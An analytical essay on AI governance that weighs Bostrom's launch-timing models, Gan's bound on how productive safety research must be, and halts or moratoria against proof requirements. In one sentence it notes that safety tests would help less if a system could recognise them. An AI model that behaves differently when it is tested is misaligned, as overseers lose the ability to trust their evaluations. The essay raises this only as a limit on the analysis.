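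Bostrom has answered similar objections from forum commenters. He thinks counting only existing people may be one part of a sensible view, and that it helps to work out the parts separately, but he says he would not argue that it is the correct view or the one he holds all things considered. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. He says people's wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he has left for later.

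His defence of studying one view at a time is reasonable, and he says plainly that his models do not imply any particular policy. But he sums up their practical message as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach advanced AI quickly and then pause before releasing it. This advice depends on a moral assumption he doesn't claim to accept, and Haggstrom is right to worry that policymakers could remember the advice without the assumption.

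Haggstrom's claim about a 1 percent risk is a guess, though, and the evidence on what people want is mixed. Another commenter cites a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

Even modest concern for future people changes the results a great deal. The commenter who found the misprint also calculated how long people could wait if they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, people who think only of themselves do best to wait 8 months, and they can expect to live about 1,120 more years. People who accept 1,008 years can wait about 11 years, when the risk is about 6 percent, compared with about 19 percent after 8 months. Giving up 10 percent delays launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's undiscounted table. Most parents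 and grandparents probably think more like this than like either extreme.

Counting future generations mainly raises *v*. A 50-year delay is a disaster for people who would die during it, but it matters little if humanity might last for thousands of centuries. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they lower existential risk. The value of a halted world then depends largely on whether people eventually build safe AI. A halt that became permanent could still be a great loss, because no one would ever receive the benefits.

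Bostrom says that an analysis of the odds is useful whoever ought to decide about AI, just as it is useful to a patient making the final decision about surgery. This is true, but patients risk only their own lives. Whoever launched superintelligence would choose one launch date for people whose best dates differ by a decade or more, so it is more important that those people have a say.

The 0-to-1 scale also leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. A commenter fears that a superintelligence might serve a few powerful people who then dominate everyone else forever. If some launches would end that way, they should score below zero, and a halt would look better than it does in these calculations.

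### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Governments may prefer to make two promises rather than choose a launch date. They would promise the public that the danger will stay below a limit, and promise industry that development won't fall too far behind. Gan asks how productive safety research has to be for a regulator to keep both promises.

In the main scenario, the regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 0.049 a month and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. The bound works as follows:

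1. **Find how much safer the last model has to be.** With no safety knowledge, just having it in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Researchers have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times.
2. **Find the fastest possible learning.** If a lab put all its computing power into safety research, and each month's research protected people as much as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, one halving would take 2.9 months. All of them would take 17.2 months.
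3. **Compare this with the time available.** Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the delay can add 12, which makes 30. So research must be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, as productive as those judgments imply.

Below 0.57, no rule can meet both guarantees. At that level, a month of research at a lab's usual effort would remove about 4.8 percent of all later hazard, compared with 8.3 percent in the main scenario.

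A research productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that all computing power goes to safety research and none to building the models. Gan finds a rule that certainly works from 0.69 upwards. Under this rule, the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then develops at the original pace, using the larger computers it has by then. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any rule would work. If half of what researchers learned from early models became useless, the same rule would need research to be more productive than in the main scenario.

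These figures depend more on the AI Futures Project's judgments about safety research than on its view of the overall danger. If every hazard were smaller and the regulator lowered the limit in proportion, the 0.57 would stay the same.

A pause can lower the risk even when research is far too weak to deliver both safety and speed. In the earlier example, a year's pause broke even when research was about a tenth as productive as in the main scenario. So over a wide range of productivity, a pause is worthwhile but a regulator would be wrong to guarantee both safety and speed.

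A regulator who keeps the safety limit must accept longer delays as research gets less productive. By the same arithmetic, the delay is at least 16 months if research is half as productive as in the main scenario and nearly 13 years if it is a tenth as productive. Gan chose the 12-month limit because a rival might catch up in about that time, so a longer delay would be much safer if the rival had agreed to stop too. The regulator could instead keep the deadline and accept more danger, but that is hard to defend if the danger is the reason for regulating.

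Gan's productivity covers every kind of safety research, including testing and attempts to understand what happens inside models, so it could be high even if proof were very unlikely. But a regulator who can't rule out that all safety research is nearly useless can't honestly promise to meet both limits.

### What each kind of low chance favours

If the chance of success is low today but research is raising it quickly, the best response is for developers to halt temporarily and move computing power to safety research. The length of the halt should depend on how fast the research goes. In Bostrom's undiscounted table, if the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year and 3.9 years if it halves the risk each year.

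Nobody knows in advance how fast research will reduce the risk, so it is better to decide when to launch as results come in than to fix a date. Bostrom models this with a developer who has an advanced system but doesn't know whether its risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. The developer tests the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, launches early if it keeps passing and waits longer if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raised the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The expected result improved in both scenarios, though real tests would help less if a system could recognise them.

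**Low before a deadline.** The case for a long halt is strongest if proof is achievable but may arrive too late. Suppose the pessimist gives proof a 5 percent chance of arriving in time without a halt, but a 50 percent chance if a halt gives researchers 15 more years. If unproven methods still have a 5 percent chance of working if proof fails, the chance of a safe outcome after the halt is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, *v* is about 0.525, and a halt needs only a 10 percent chance of holding.

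People who count only expected years of life would agree. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 69 percent of people alive today would survive the 15 years, which makes *v* about 0.37, so the halt needs a 15 percent chance of holding. If a halt leads to success within most people's lifetimes, it matters much less whether one counts future generations. Because the halt has to last so long, this case favours an agreement among rivals over one company or country stopping alone.

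Formal proof may have a low chance of making general-purpose AI safe while testing, monitoring and a better understanding of models succeed. In that case, the optimist's numbers are closer to the truth, and a general halt is worthwhile only if it is fairly likely to hold. The better response is to move money and researchers to the methods that work, and stop at capability thresholds when the evidence for safety isn't good enough. Requiring a proof before development continues would be a mistake, because it would hold back systems that other methods could show to be safe. Proof would still be useful for security software and simple backup controllers.

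If it is impossible in principle to prove that AI systems much more capable than people are safe, *a* is zero however long people wait. A moratorium that requires proof would then be a permanent ban, and people should ask whether they would rather live without such systems than rely on unproven methods.

If those methods could become good enough, a halt may still be worthwhile, but it should end when the evidence is strong. If they could not, a permanent ban on the dangerous systems is better, and people could keep using weaker ones. By Bostrom's figures, even someone who only wants to live as long as possible should prefer a lasting ban if the chance of a safe outcome is below 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 3 percent.
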